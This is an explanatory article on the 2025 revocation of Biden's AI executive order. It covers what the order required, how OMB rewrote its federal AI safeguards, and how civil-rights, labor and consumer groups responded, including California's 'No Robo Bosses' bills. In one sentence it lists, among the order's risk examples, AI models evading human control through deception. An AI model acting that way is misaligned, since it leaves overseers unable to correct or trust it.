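# Civil-rights and AI safety responses to the January 2025 revocation of Biden's AI executive order

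## What the 2023 AI order did and what its revocation ended

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out how the federal government would try to make artificial intelligence safer and more trustworthy. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some concerned discrimination by automated systems, and others concerned the most powerful AI models, whose developers had to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which aimed instead at American dominance in AI.

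Civil-rights organizations objected that people whom an algorithm turns down for a job, a home or a loan were losing protection. Labor unions and consumer groups raised similar objections for workers under automated monitoring and customers of companies that use AI. AI safety groups, concerned mainly with severe harm from the most capable models, objected to the government losing developers' reports and worried about the future of the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body. These groups were defending parts of the order that differed considerably in legal force.

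### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president can easily order the Secretary of Labor to write a report, but generally needs a statute that allows it to put a new duty on a private company.

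A later president can cancel an executive order immediately, without consulting Congress or the courts. Richards gives the example of George H. W. Bush's 1992 order requiring federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions against Russia. It never did so for the 2023 AI order.

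Agency actions taken under an executive order can be harder to undo than the order itself. The Congressional Research Service explained the differences in a 2016 note, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists in *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. A new president can immediately revoke a predecessor's orders and direct agencies to withdraw their guidance, but an agency must follow a set procedure to repeal a finished regulation, which can take a long time.

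### The 2023 order, part by part

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to officials. The policy database AGORA, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying primarily to government. Five parts matter for the later dispute.

| Part | Private companies | Federal agencies | Independent regulators |
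|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, reporting | Had to report on powerful models and large computing clusters | Commerce had to impose the duty within 90 days | No role |
| 6, workers | No new duty; best practices for employers | Labor had to write the guidance | No role |
| 7, civil rights | No new duty; guidance for landlords, advertisers and federal contractors | Justice, Labor, Housing and others had to coordinate, report and write guidance | "Encouraged" to act on lending and housing |
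| 8, consumers | No new duty | Health, Transportation and Education had to produce plans, reviews or resources | "Encouraged" to use their full powers |
| 10, government's own AI | Affected only as suppliers | Had to follow minimum safeguards set by the White House budget office | Outside the order's definition of "agency" |

Section 4.2 was the only part of the order that placed requirements directly on companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. Developers had to give the government their training plans, their safety test results, and an account of who held a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the holders protected them. The section did not let officials block a release or order a company to fix a model.

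It covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Later laws tend to use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

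A definition based on capability is hard to apply to a model that a company has not yet trained. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order used a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold was 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and a sufficiently fast internal network. At full capacity, such a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order was revoked and appears in state laws.

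A companion provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Proposed rules are not binding, so the provision itself did not oblige the companies to report anything.

Sections 6, 7 and 8 gave the private sector only advice. For example, the Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish best practices for employers, covering job displacement, job quality and the collection of data about employees, and other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging their use. The order also called for guidance that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. That obligation came from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and applied with or without the order.

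Much of section 7 is similar. The Attorney General had to coordinate the enforcement of *existing* civil-rights laws where AI was involved, and to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the Labor Department on hiring by federal contractors. The Department of Agriculture had to issue guidance to state and local administrators of its food and other benefit programs, including on when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer.

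Biden did less where an independent regulator was in charge, either because he lacked the power to do more or because he chose not to. The order's definition of "agency" excludes these regulators, so it only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring lenders to test their underwriting models for bias. Section 8 opens with a similar invitation to all independent regulators. This is a weakness in the consumer part of the order, because independent regulators are responsible for much of American consumer protection.

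These provisions use two terms that the order doesn't define. **Algorithmic discrimination** occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people in a legally protected group worse or produces worse results for them. **Disparate impact** is a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Suppose a landlord's software rejects everyone with an eviction record. The rule is the same for all applicants, but if it shuts out one racial group far more often than others and the landlord cannot justify it, a rejected applicant might win a disparate-impact claim without evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. When software makes the decision, there may be no intent to find, so it matters a good deal whether the law accepts such claims.

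Section 10 dealt most directly with civil rights, though it applied to the government's own AI. Biden told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, checks for disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination, notice to the people affected, and human reconsideration of adverse decisions. OMB did this in a March 2024 memo, M-24-10, and issued another on buying AI, M-24-18, later that year. National security systems were exempt.

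Nobody outside government could enforce the 2023 order in court, because Section 13(c), a standard clause in such orders, disclaimed any legal right against the United States. Someone wrongly denied a benefit because of a federal algorithm could still sue under a civil-rights statute or the Constitution.

### 20 and 23 January 2025

Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which rescinded a list of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is number 59 of 78, by the count in a later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump gave no reason specific to AI in the preamble, where he criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order on the ground that it stifled innovation, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Ends Biden Era AI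 Executive Order*. The list also included Biden's orders on racial equity and policing, which section 7 of the AI order had drawn on.

Trump issued the replacement order, *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

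The revocation happened on 20 January, although some groups' statements date it to 23 January. The mistake is easy to make because the first section of the replacement order of 23 January reads "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But its fifth section refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which implies that the revocation had already happened. The note to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* also attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148 and dates it to 20 January. The OECD (2026) makes the reverse error in its policy database, where it dates the replacement order to 20 January and attributes the revocation to it.

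### What stopped, what went under review and what stood

The order's instructions lapsed on 20 January. Commerce no longer had a presidential order directing it to demand reports from developers, and the White House AI Council lost its basis in section 12. Agencies could drop their unfinished tasks.

Relatively few of the order's tasks were still unfinished when it was revoked. The longest deadline in sections 6 and 7 was 365 days, which ran out in October 2024. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the outgoing administration had reported meeting its goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. That is the administration's account of its own work, but The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* also describes much of the agencies' work as complete. Finished guidance documents remain in place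 after the revocation unless someone withdraws them. Developer reporting was a continuing duty, so the revocation could end it more directly than almost anything else in the order.

The new order put the work already finished under Biden's order under review and required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, so far as the law allowed. The review had to begin immediately but had no end date, as Wiley pointed out in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025). OMB had until 24 March to revise its two memos. In April it replaced them with new ones, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* treats as largely continuous with the old.

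The AI Safety Institute was similarly vulnerable. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes it as created "in the wake of" the order, and Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) lists it among the further steps taken after the signing. Revoking the order therefore did not close the institute, although the order's text had never protected it.

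The revocation's effect on regulations was the least clear. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), could not tell whether final rules based partly on the 2023 order would survive. Their examples were the Commerce Department's framework on the spread of AI technology and a Department of Health and Human Services rule on the transparency of algorithms in health software. To remove such rules, the administration would have to use a slower process than revoking an order.

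A third group of protections never depended on the 2023 order. The Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the other statutes that Biden had asked agencies to apply to AI remained law, although how vigorously agencies enforce them can vary. The Defense Production Act also remained, so a later president could try to use it again to require reports from AI developers. Congress had passed several AI statutes, and Trump had signed two AI orders in his first term. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements that were current as of July 2025, drawn from statutes, orders and guidance, including a yearly inventory of each agency's AI uses. Trump also left in place two of Biden's last orders that touched AI, on data centers and cybersecurity, on his first day back in office, though he revoked the data-center order in July 2025.

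State law stood too. Biden's order had not displaced it, and the revocation did not touch it.

### When an argument counts as carried

Many of the critics took their case to state legislatures. If a state now requires something they wanted, their argument may or may not have been the cause. An argument *carried* if it influenced a later state law, and three kinds of evidence bear on that. The first is whether the law's text imposes, in similar terms, the protection that the critics said the country had lost. The second is the reasons the sponsors gave, especially whether they cited the federal withdrawal. The third is the lobbying record, which can show whether the groups that made the argument worked for the bill, opposed it or took no part.

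A state bill's wording is the easiest evidence to check, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. The safeguards in section 10 of the 2023 order came from two earlier federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from the standards agency NIST, and a state drafter could have copied from either one. Some state bills also predate the revocation. Colorado enacted its law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and that summer California's legislature passed a frontier-model bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed. A bill from 2025 or 2026 that borrows from either of these state bills may have nothing to do with Trump's revocation of the order, unless its sponsors or backers connect the two.

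## Civil-rights groups on losing protection against algorithmic discrimination

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published the fullest civil-rights case against Trump's AI orders in the new administration's first weeks. Its lawyers Olga Akselrod and Cody Venzke began with the fact that companies and agencies already use software to decide who gets a job, who gets a loan and who goes to jail. Many organizations adopted these tools without first checking that they were fair or suited to the task. Some applicants lose a job because a program ranks them below someone equally qualified, and some people lose benefits because a program wrongly flags them for fraud. They struggle to contest these decisions when they can't see how the program reached them or don't know that one was used. Under Biden, agencies had begun to test their own systems, disclose them to the public and advise companies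 on complying with civil-rights law. If the government drops that work and does little to replace it, the harm will continue and fewer people will detect it.

The claim that people lost protection is much stronger for some people than for others. People applying for federal benefits had recently gained real safeguards, but the civil-rights part of the 2023 order put no new duty on companies, so people rejected by a private employer's software could only hope that employers would follow federal advice. Akselrod and Venzke were fairly candid about these limits. They called Biden's measures "modest" and wrote that the protections covered "at least some" of the government's uses of AI.

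### What the groups said in January 2025

On the day of the revocation, Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected to a repeal "with no thoughtful replacement" in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. Nelson also asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety tests. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, responded more mildly. Givens told MeriTalk that agencies had put significant time into guidance that largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities, and that adopting AI responsibly was in everyone's interest "with or without the Order in effect".

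The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, called the revocation "an incredible mistake" on 21 January. It warned that without safeguards in the government's own use of AI, people could unfairly lose access to housing, health care and financial aid. It also gave the only named case in these early statements, saying that Gene Lokken had lost lifesaving care because of an algorithm at the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Lokken's family made that allegation in a lawsuit, which the company has contested. Even if the allegation is true, the case is better evidence that algorithms can hurt people than that the 2023 order would have helped, because the order placed no new duty on private insurers such as UnitedHealthcare.

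Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, overstated what the order did. Gill said it protected families from AI discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and warned that revoking it would end those protections. In both areas, the order only asked agencies for guidance or a report. The Fair Housing Act, not the order, prohibits discrimination by landlords, and it remained law.

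Some of the best-known civil-rights organizations said little or nothing about AI the week of the revocation. In *LDF Condemns Trump's First Round of Executive Orders and Forecasts Legal Action* (2025), the Legal Defense Fund objected to orders on voting, policing, birthright citizenship, the death penalty, transgender people and diversity programs, but did not mention AI. It appears to have issued no separate statement on AI that week. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's dated list of 2025 statements has nothing specifically on AI before December. On an undated page about Trump's first orders, the group gave the revocation one sentence, between policing and voter registration. By December, when Trump moved against state AI laws, it was discussing AI at length in *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*.

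This early silence is weak evidence that the groups were indifferent. Trump was also rescinding a longstanding order against discrimination by federal contractors, and that order directly affected far more workers than any AI guidance did. The Leadership Conference's next statement, *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division*, came out on 23 January, the day Trump signed the replacement AI order, but it covered only the contractor change and the wider attack on diversity programs.

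### Objections to the replacement order

The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave civil-rights groups a more specific reason to worry. In it, Trump told OMB to revise M-24-10, its memo on agencies' own use of AI, within 60 days. The memo had survived the revocation. He also declared that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's 2020 order on AI had mentioned civil rights and civil liberties, but the new one did not.

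Nik Marda, who had worked in Biden's White House science office, said in Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) that the order looked like "an attempt to strip all the civil rights protections out" of the government's own use of AI. Marda added that this would depart from Trump's 2020 order and from the bipartisan law that requires OMB to issue guidance on that use, both of which name civil rights as an objective.

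On 31 January, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) criticized the replacement order for removing basic safety and transparency requirements "with no alternative protections proposed". EPIC treated this order as the one that had overturned Biden's, so its complaint covers both the revocation and the replacement. Akselrod and Venzke distinguished the two, but they also wrote that Trump was set to "completely roll back" Biden's protections.

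### What M-24-10 required

The best test of these predictions is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the OMB memo known as M-24-10. It was the strongest civil-rights safeguard to come out of the 2023 order, and OMB has since rewritten it. The original memo's strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services.

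Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow a list of minimum practices or stop using the system. They had to complete an impact assessment, a documented study of what a system is for and whom it may harm. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results.

For rights-impacting AI, agencies had further duties:

- They had to record whether the data revealed race, age or another protected trait, and whether the model could use some other attribute as a proxy for it.
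- They had to check whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to stop using it for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.
- They had to consult the communities affected.
- They had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and where practicable offer human review and a way to opt out of the AI altogether.

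Under the OMB memo, an agency could request an extension of up to a year, and its chief AI officer could waive a required practice if following it would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. But the memo also covered independent regulators, which Biden's order had not, because OMB took its definition of "agency" from the 2020 and 2022 statutes in which Congress had asked for such guidance.

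The December deadline fell seven weeks before Trump took office, so the full requirements were very new when the groups began to defend them. OMB replaced them four months after they took effect.

### What OMB kept and cut

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merged M-24-10's separate categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI", with a broadly similar scope.

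| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of performance across demographic groups | Yes | Not expressly; agencies must document potential effects on civil rights |
| Monitoring after deployment | Yes, with specific checks for discrimination | Yes, where feasible, including for possible civil-rights violations |
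| Notice that AI led to an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Public input | Consultation with affected communities | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Duty to stop using non-compliant AI | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

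Suppose an agency uses a model to help decide who gets a disaster-relief grant, and the model underrates claims from certain neighborhoods. Under M-24-10, the agency had to check whether neighborhood was standing in for race, compare the model's performance between racial groups, and tell rejected applicants that AI had led to the decision. Under M-25-21, it must still test the model, document any potential effect on civil rights, and give applicants a chance to appeal. But applicants may never learn that a model was involved, and the agency may never make the comparison that would reveal the pattern. OMB kept most of the requirements for correcting bad decisions but cut much of what would help people discover them, and discovery was central to the groups' argument in January.

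OMB also made it easier for an agency to decide that a system falls outside the rules. Both memos list uses that OMB presumes need the safeguards. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use didn't need them. The officer had to complete a documented risk assessment first and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make that decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies must publish a summary, but OMB sees the decision itself only if it asks.

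Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that OMB shortened the list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact, removing election integrity and many education uses, including software that influences admissions or detects cheating. Agencies may still have to apply the safeguards to such education tools, because the general definition of high-impact AI includes access to education, but this is no longer presumed.

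The new memo and Biden's state the grounds for a waiver in the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), a comparison for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the new standard as more permissive. The paper correctly identifies the exemption for pilot programs as new. An agency can skip the minimum practices for a pilot if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves it, but the agency must still apply them where practicable.

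### Verdicts on the new memo

The ACLU gave M-25-21 a mixed review the day it came out. It welcomed that the memo kept "several critical safeguards", including testing, impact assessments, human oversight, appeals and the duty to discontinue AI that is not safe or fair enough. It objected to the loss of express notice of adverse decisions, saying this weakened transparency for the people affected. The result was much better than the ACLU's own lawyers had predicted a few weeks earlier.

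Friedler and Selbst found the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences, though they also concluded that OMB had given bias and equity a lower priority. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 and so has some stake in its legacy, but the text of the memos supports their judgment. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was more critical in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*. She argued that Biden had used the government's buying power to encourage the science behind trustworthy AI, whereas the new memo seemed to treat that science as an obstacle.

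The prediction that all civil-rights safeguards would disappear was therefore wrong, at least on paper. The law that Marda cited is probably part of the reason. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on mitigating bias in federal AI, so Trump could have the memo rewritten but could not simply abolish it. Friedler and Selbst suggest a more practical reason, that an organization as large as the federal government needs such instructions to function. Both explanations could be true even if the January criticism persuaded no one.

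Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT doubted whether agencies would carry out the memo faithfully. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), Anex-Ries called the memo "encouraging" but contrasted it with reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was using AI in ways that could compromise sensitive data.

There is still little evidence on implementation. Most agencies published their compliance plans in September and October 2025. The plans describe how agencies intend to manage AI but don't show whether they catch discrimination. Langevin looked closely at four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had granted any waivers. The Labor Department had an impact-assessment form, but the completed assessment did not appear to be public.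 A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedures. Langevin also cites a 2023 study which found that agencies had verifiably completed fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier major federal AI policies.

### Whether safeguards slow innovation

The White House justified the change mainly by saying that Biden's rules would stifle innovation. In a fact sheet issued with the replacement order and quoted by Route Fifty, it criticized "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. That criticism fits the civil-rights provisions poorly, since any burden they put on companies would have been indirect, for instance if companies treated federal advice as binding or had to produce extra documentation to sell to the government.

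The complaint is more plausible for agencies themselves. When the White House (2025) announced the April memos, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. Langevin criticizes the new memo but gives this some support, citing an earlier finding by the Federation of American Scientists that agencies and vendors had trouble navigating AI guidance on top of ordinary procurement rules.

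EPIC replied that there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had stifled the spread of AI. Akselrod and Venzke argued that safeguards make innovation more useful, because automated systems that agencies deploy without them have often been costly and inaccurate. They did not name any of these systems.

The most relevant figure comes from MeriTalk, which reported that agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, up from 757 the year before. Biden's order was in force throughout that growth, so it did not stop agencies from adopting AI. But adoption might have grown faster without the order, and part of the increase may come from better counting, because OMB had expanded the inventories. The figure is especially weak evidence about the effect of the minimum practices, which became compulsory only in December 2024.

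Neither side in these exchanges measured how much delay a safeguard causes or how much harm it prevents. But OMB's choices in April count somewhat against the administration's broader claim, because officials wrote a memo to speed up the use of AI and still kept testing, impact assessments and the duty to shut down systems that fail to comply.

### The July 2025 action plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI action plan that Trump had requested in January. He also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which concerns the large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) that agencies buy.

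The ACLU objected to the plan's pressure on states that regulate AI and to a proposal to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI risk framework. Venzke warned that the deletion could prevent developers from considering discriminatory harms. This is too strong, because the framework is voluntary and developers could still test for discrimination. But the deletion could still matter, since many organizations use the framework as a checklist and M-24-10 had recommended it to agencies.

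The Leadership Conference now looked mainly to Congress. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, of its technology center, asked for laws that would require regular audits, prohibit discriminatory algorithms and increase transparency. She urged companies to adopt the center's guidelines in the meantime. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) was less hostile to the plan. Its president, Lisa Rice, praised the parts on consumer protection, workforce training and energy, but opposed the "Woke AI" order, arguing that models learn from data that reflect past discrimination and therefore need testing and correction.

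Rice and the White House both say they want unbiased models, but they disagree about where bias comes from. The White House worries about political views that developers build into a model, while Rice worries about patterns a model picks up from its data unless developers intervene. A correction that Rice would regard as removing bias could therefore look to the White House like adding it. OMB had already moved toward the White House's view in April, when it dropped the instruction to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" and kept the references to unlawful discrimination. How far unequal results count as unlawful discrimination is a separate dispute. But even to apply the narrower standard of unlawful discrimination, an agency has to know how its system treats different groups, and OMB no longer expressly tells agencies to find out.

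## Labor and consumer groups on losing protection at work and in the market

A warehouse can track every worker with the same software, set them all the same quota and dismiss whoever falls behind. If the quota is too high, everyone suffers, but discrimination law may offer no remedy because the company has singled nobody out by race, sex or age. Labor groups worried about such harms, including constant surveillance, a faster pace of work, firing by software, job loss and lower pay. Consumer groups objected similarly to companies using personal data to work out how much each customer will pay. In both cases the company gains bargaining power because it knows far more about the worker or customer than they can learn about it.

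Employers often use surveillance to monitor what workers do together. In testimony to the House education and workforce committee, Steffens described companies that scan emails for words suggesting union organizing and use key cards and GPS to spot workers gathering to talk. A school bus driver told researchers that cameras installed to protect children now pointed at the drivers, and that managers used the footage in personnel matters.

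### The Labor Department's advice to employers

The Labor Department published the advice that the 2023 order had requested, releasing principles for AI at work in May 2024 and more detailed best practices that October. The department asked employers to involve workers and their unions in adopting AI, tell workers which AI systems were in use, have humans oversee significant employment decisions, limit the data they collected, and retrain people whose jobs AI changed or eliminated. Employers could ignore the advice without penalty except where it restated existing law.

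The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the labor movement, described a wider loss of protection in *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, published after the July 2025 action plan. Under Biden, the National Labor Relations Board had issued guidance on surveillance that interferes with organizing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had explained how credit-reporting law limits the monitoring and scoring of workers, and the Federal Trade Commission had investigated software that sets prices from personal data. According to EPI, the new administration removed relevant documents from public websites, rolled back many of the worker protections and made deep cuts to the agencies involved.

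Much of that loss did not come from the revocation. All three bodies are independent regulators, so new leaders could have dropped their work even if the 2023 order had stayed in place. The cuts to agencies may matter more than the lost guidance, because a worker who suspects illegal monitoring usually depends on an agency to investigate it.

### Job quality and the administration's answer

The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-wage workers, objected that Trump's approach ignored AI's effect on jobs that survive. Its government affairs manager, Josh Boxerman, told The Guardian in 2025 that the approach "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers". He pointed to productivity pressure in Amazon's warehouses, ride-share drivers managed by an app, and apps that undercut nurses' pay, all cases in which the job remains but the employer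 has made it worse.

The administration answered that workers would gain from growth and training. Vice President JD Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path for AI" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, though EPI noted that he gave no policy details. The July action plan called workers "central" to AI policy and proposed substantial retraining. But it omitted discrimination, pay and other legal problems raised by AI at work, as lawyers pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025).

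Trump's AI plan proposed courses in AI literacy, apprenticeships in the trades that build data centers, retraining for displaced workers, and a research hub to track AI's effects on jobs and wages (Wu, 2025). In *Trump’s AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not A Seat at the Table*, Wu, a recent law graduate who researches AI governance, objected that data centers create few jobs once construction ends, and that the plan gave workers no say in how employers use AI or who benefits from it.

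Retraining could help someone whose job disappears, but it does little for a warehouse packer who keeps the job and has to work faster under closer monitoring. Evidence on job losses was mixed. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* cited Yale Budget Lab research that found no clear disruption to the labor market almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. By April 2026, Revelio Labs, a labor-market data company, had found that industries more exposed to AI were losing a disproportionate number of entry-level jobs. If AI displaces few workers, Boxerman's complaint about job quality becomes more important than job loss, the problem the administration proposed to solve. Retraining matters more if many workers are displaced, but so does the number of jobs available to retrain for.

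### The AFL-CIO's agenda and union contracts

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million members, published its own agenda on 15 October 2025. Its president, Liz Shuler, rejected what she called a "false choice" between competing with other countries and respecting workers' rights. The federation wanted companies to be open about the data they collect, humans to review automated decisions, and the government to disclose where it uses AI. It also wanted a ban on using AI to obstruct unions or penalize workers. It supported retraining, but not as a "low-quality band-aid" for workers who had no real path to another job.

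The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) went further than the Labor Department's advice by calling for worker input from research and development onward, including at the bargaining table, and for enforcement strong enough to make employers "think twice". *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, reports that Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, urged the administration to build the principles into federal AI policy and purchasing.

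Unions could obtain some of these protections without new legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) describes several contracts:

- The Culinary Workers Union won advance notice before casinos introduce new technology.
- The NewsGuild and the Writers Guild of America won terms such as oversight of how employers introduce AI, or notice before a company licenses their members' work to train models.
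- SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won a requirement in 2023 that studios get an actor's consent and pay for a digital replica.

The actors' deal came more than a year before the revocation, so Trump's orders cannot be why unions began to bargain over AI, but losing federal support gave them another reason to continue. Employers ask for contract language that preserves management's right to choose technology, so that they can adapt as it changes. Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, said that even with such a clause, an employer must notify the union and discuss the effects on staff.

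Union contracts leave out most American workers, since only about a tenth have a union. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, complained of having to proceed "contract by contract, court by court". Unions also do better where they represent much of an industry, as the Culinary Workers do in casinos. The warehouse workers, drivers and agency nurses whom Boxerman described often lack that bargaining power.

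A state cannot easily give unions a new right to bargain over AI. As Wu explains, courts have generally held that the National Labor Relations Act preempts, or displaces, state regulation of bargaining. Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy has therefore proposed that federal law require employers to bargain over the decision to deploy AI. Unions turned instead to state laws that set minimum standards for all employers.

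### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped California employers from disciplining or firing workers based solely on the output of an automated system. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), it would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion or other protected traits. Employers would have had to tell workers in advance that they used automated systems, and to notify anyone they disciplined or fired mainly because of one. In a press release reported by HR Dive, McNerney said that hundreds of "bossware" products were available and that some were causing errors such as accidental terminations.

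Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared the concern but called the restrictions "overly broad" and argued that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the same uses. The law firm Mintz pointed out in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) that he did not explain how far those rules would go.

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, and had narrowed the proposal considerably by the time Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

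| Provision | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline or dismissal by software alone | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring protected traits | Banned | Banned |
| Notice before the employer uses a system | Required | Not required |
| Notice after a decision that relies mainly on software | Required | Required |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not expressly covered |

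The change in coverage matters most to gig workers. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* had highlighted the 2025 bill's coverage of contractors. As late as June 2026, the new bill also referred to "workers" and "deactivation", the usual term for removing a driver from an app, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted rules on discipline and firing instead protect an "employee". Legislators defined that word fairly broadly and left a reference to deactivation in the enforcement section, so a driver might still argue for coverage. But California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law probably leaves them out.

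The Senate's version also barred systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The final law bans such predictions only when an employer uses them to penalize someone for exercising a legal right. An employer may not use software to identify likely union supporters and then punish them, but may still predict who is likely to quit.

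The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also sets rules for employers that rely "primarily" on software. If a scoring program recommends that a warehouse dismiss a packer for slow work, a human must corroborate the decision before the warehouse acts on it. The warehouse may not use the score if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the score inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the warehouse dismisses the packer, it must give written notice that it relied mainly on an automated system, and the packer can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

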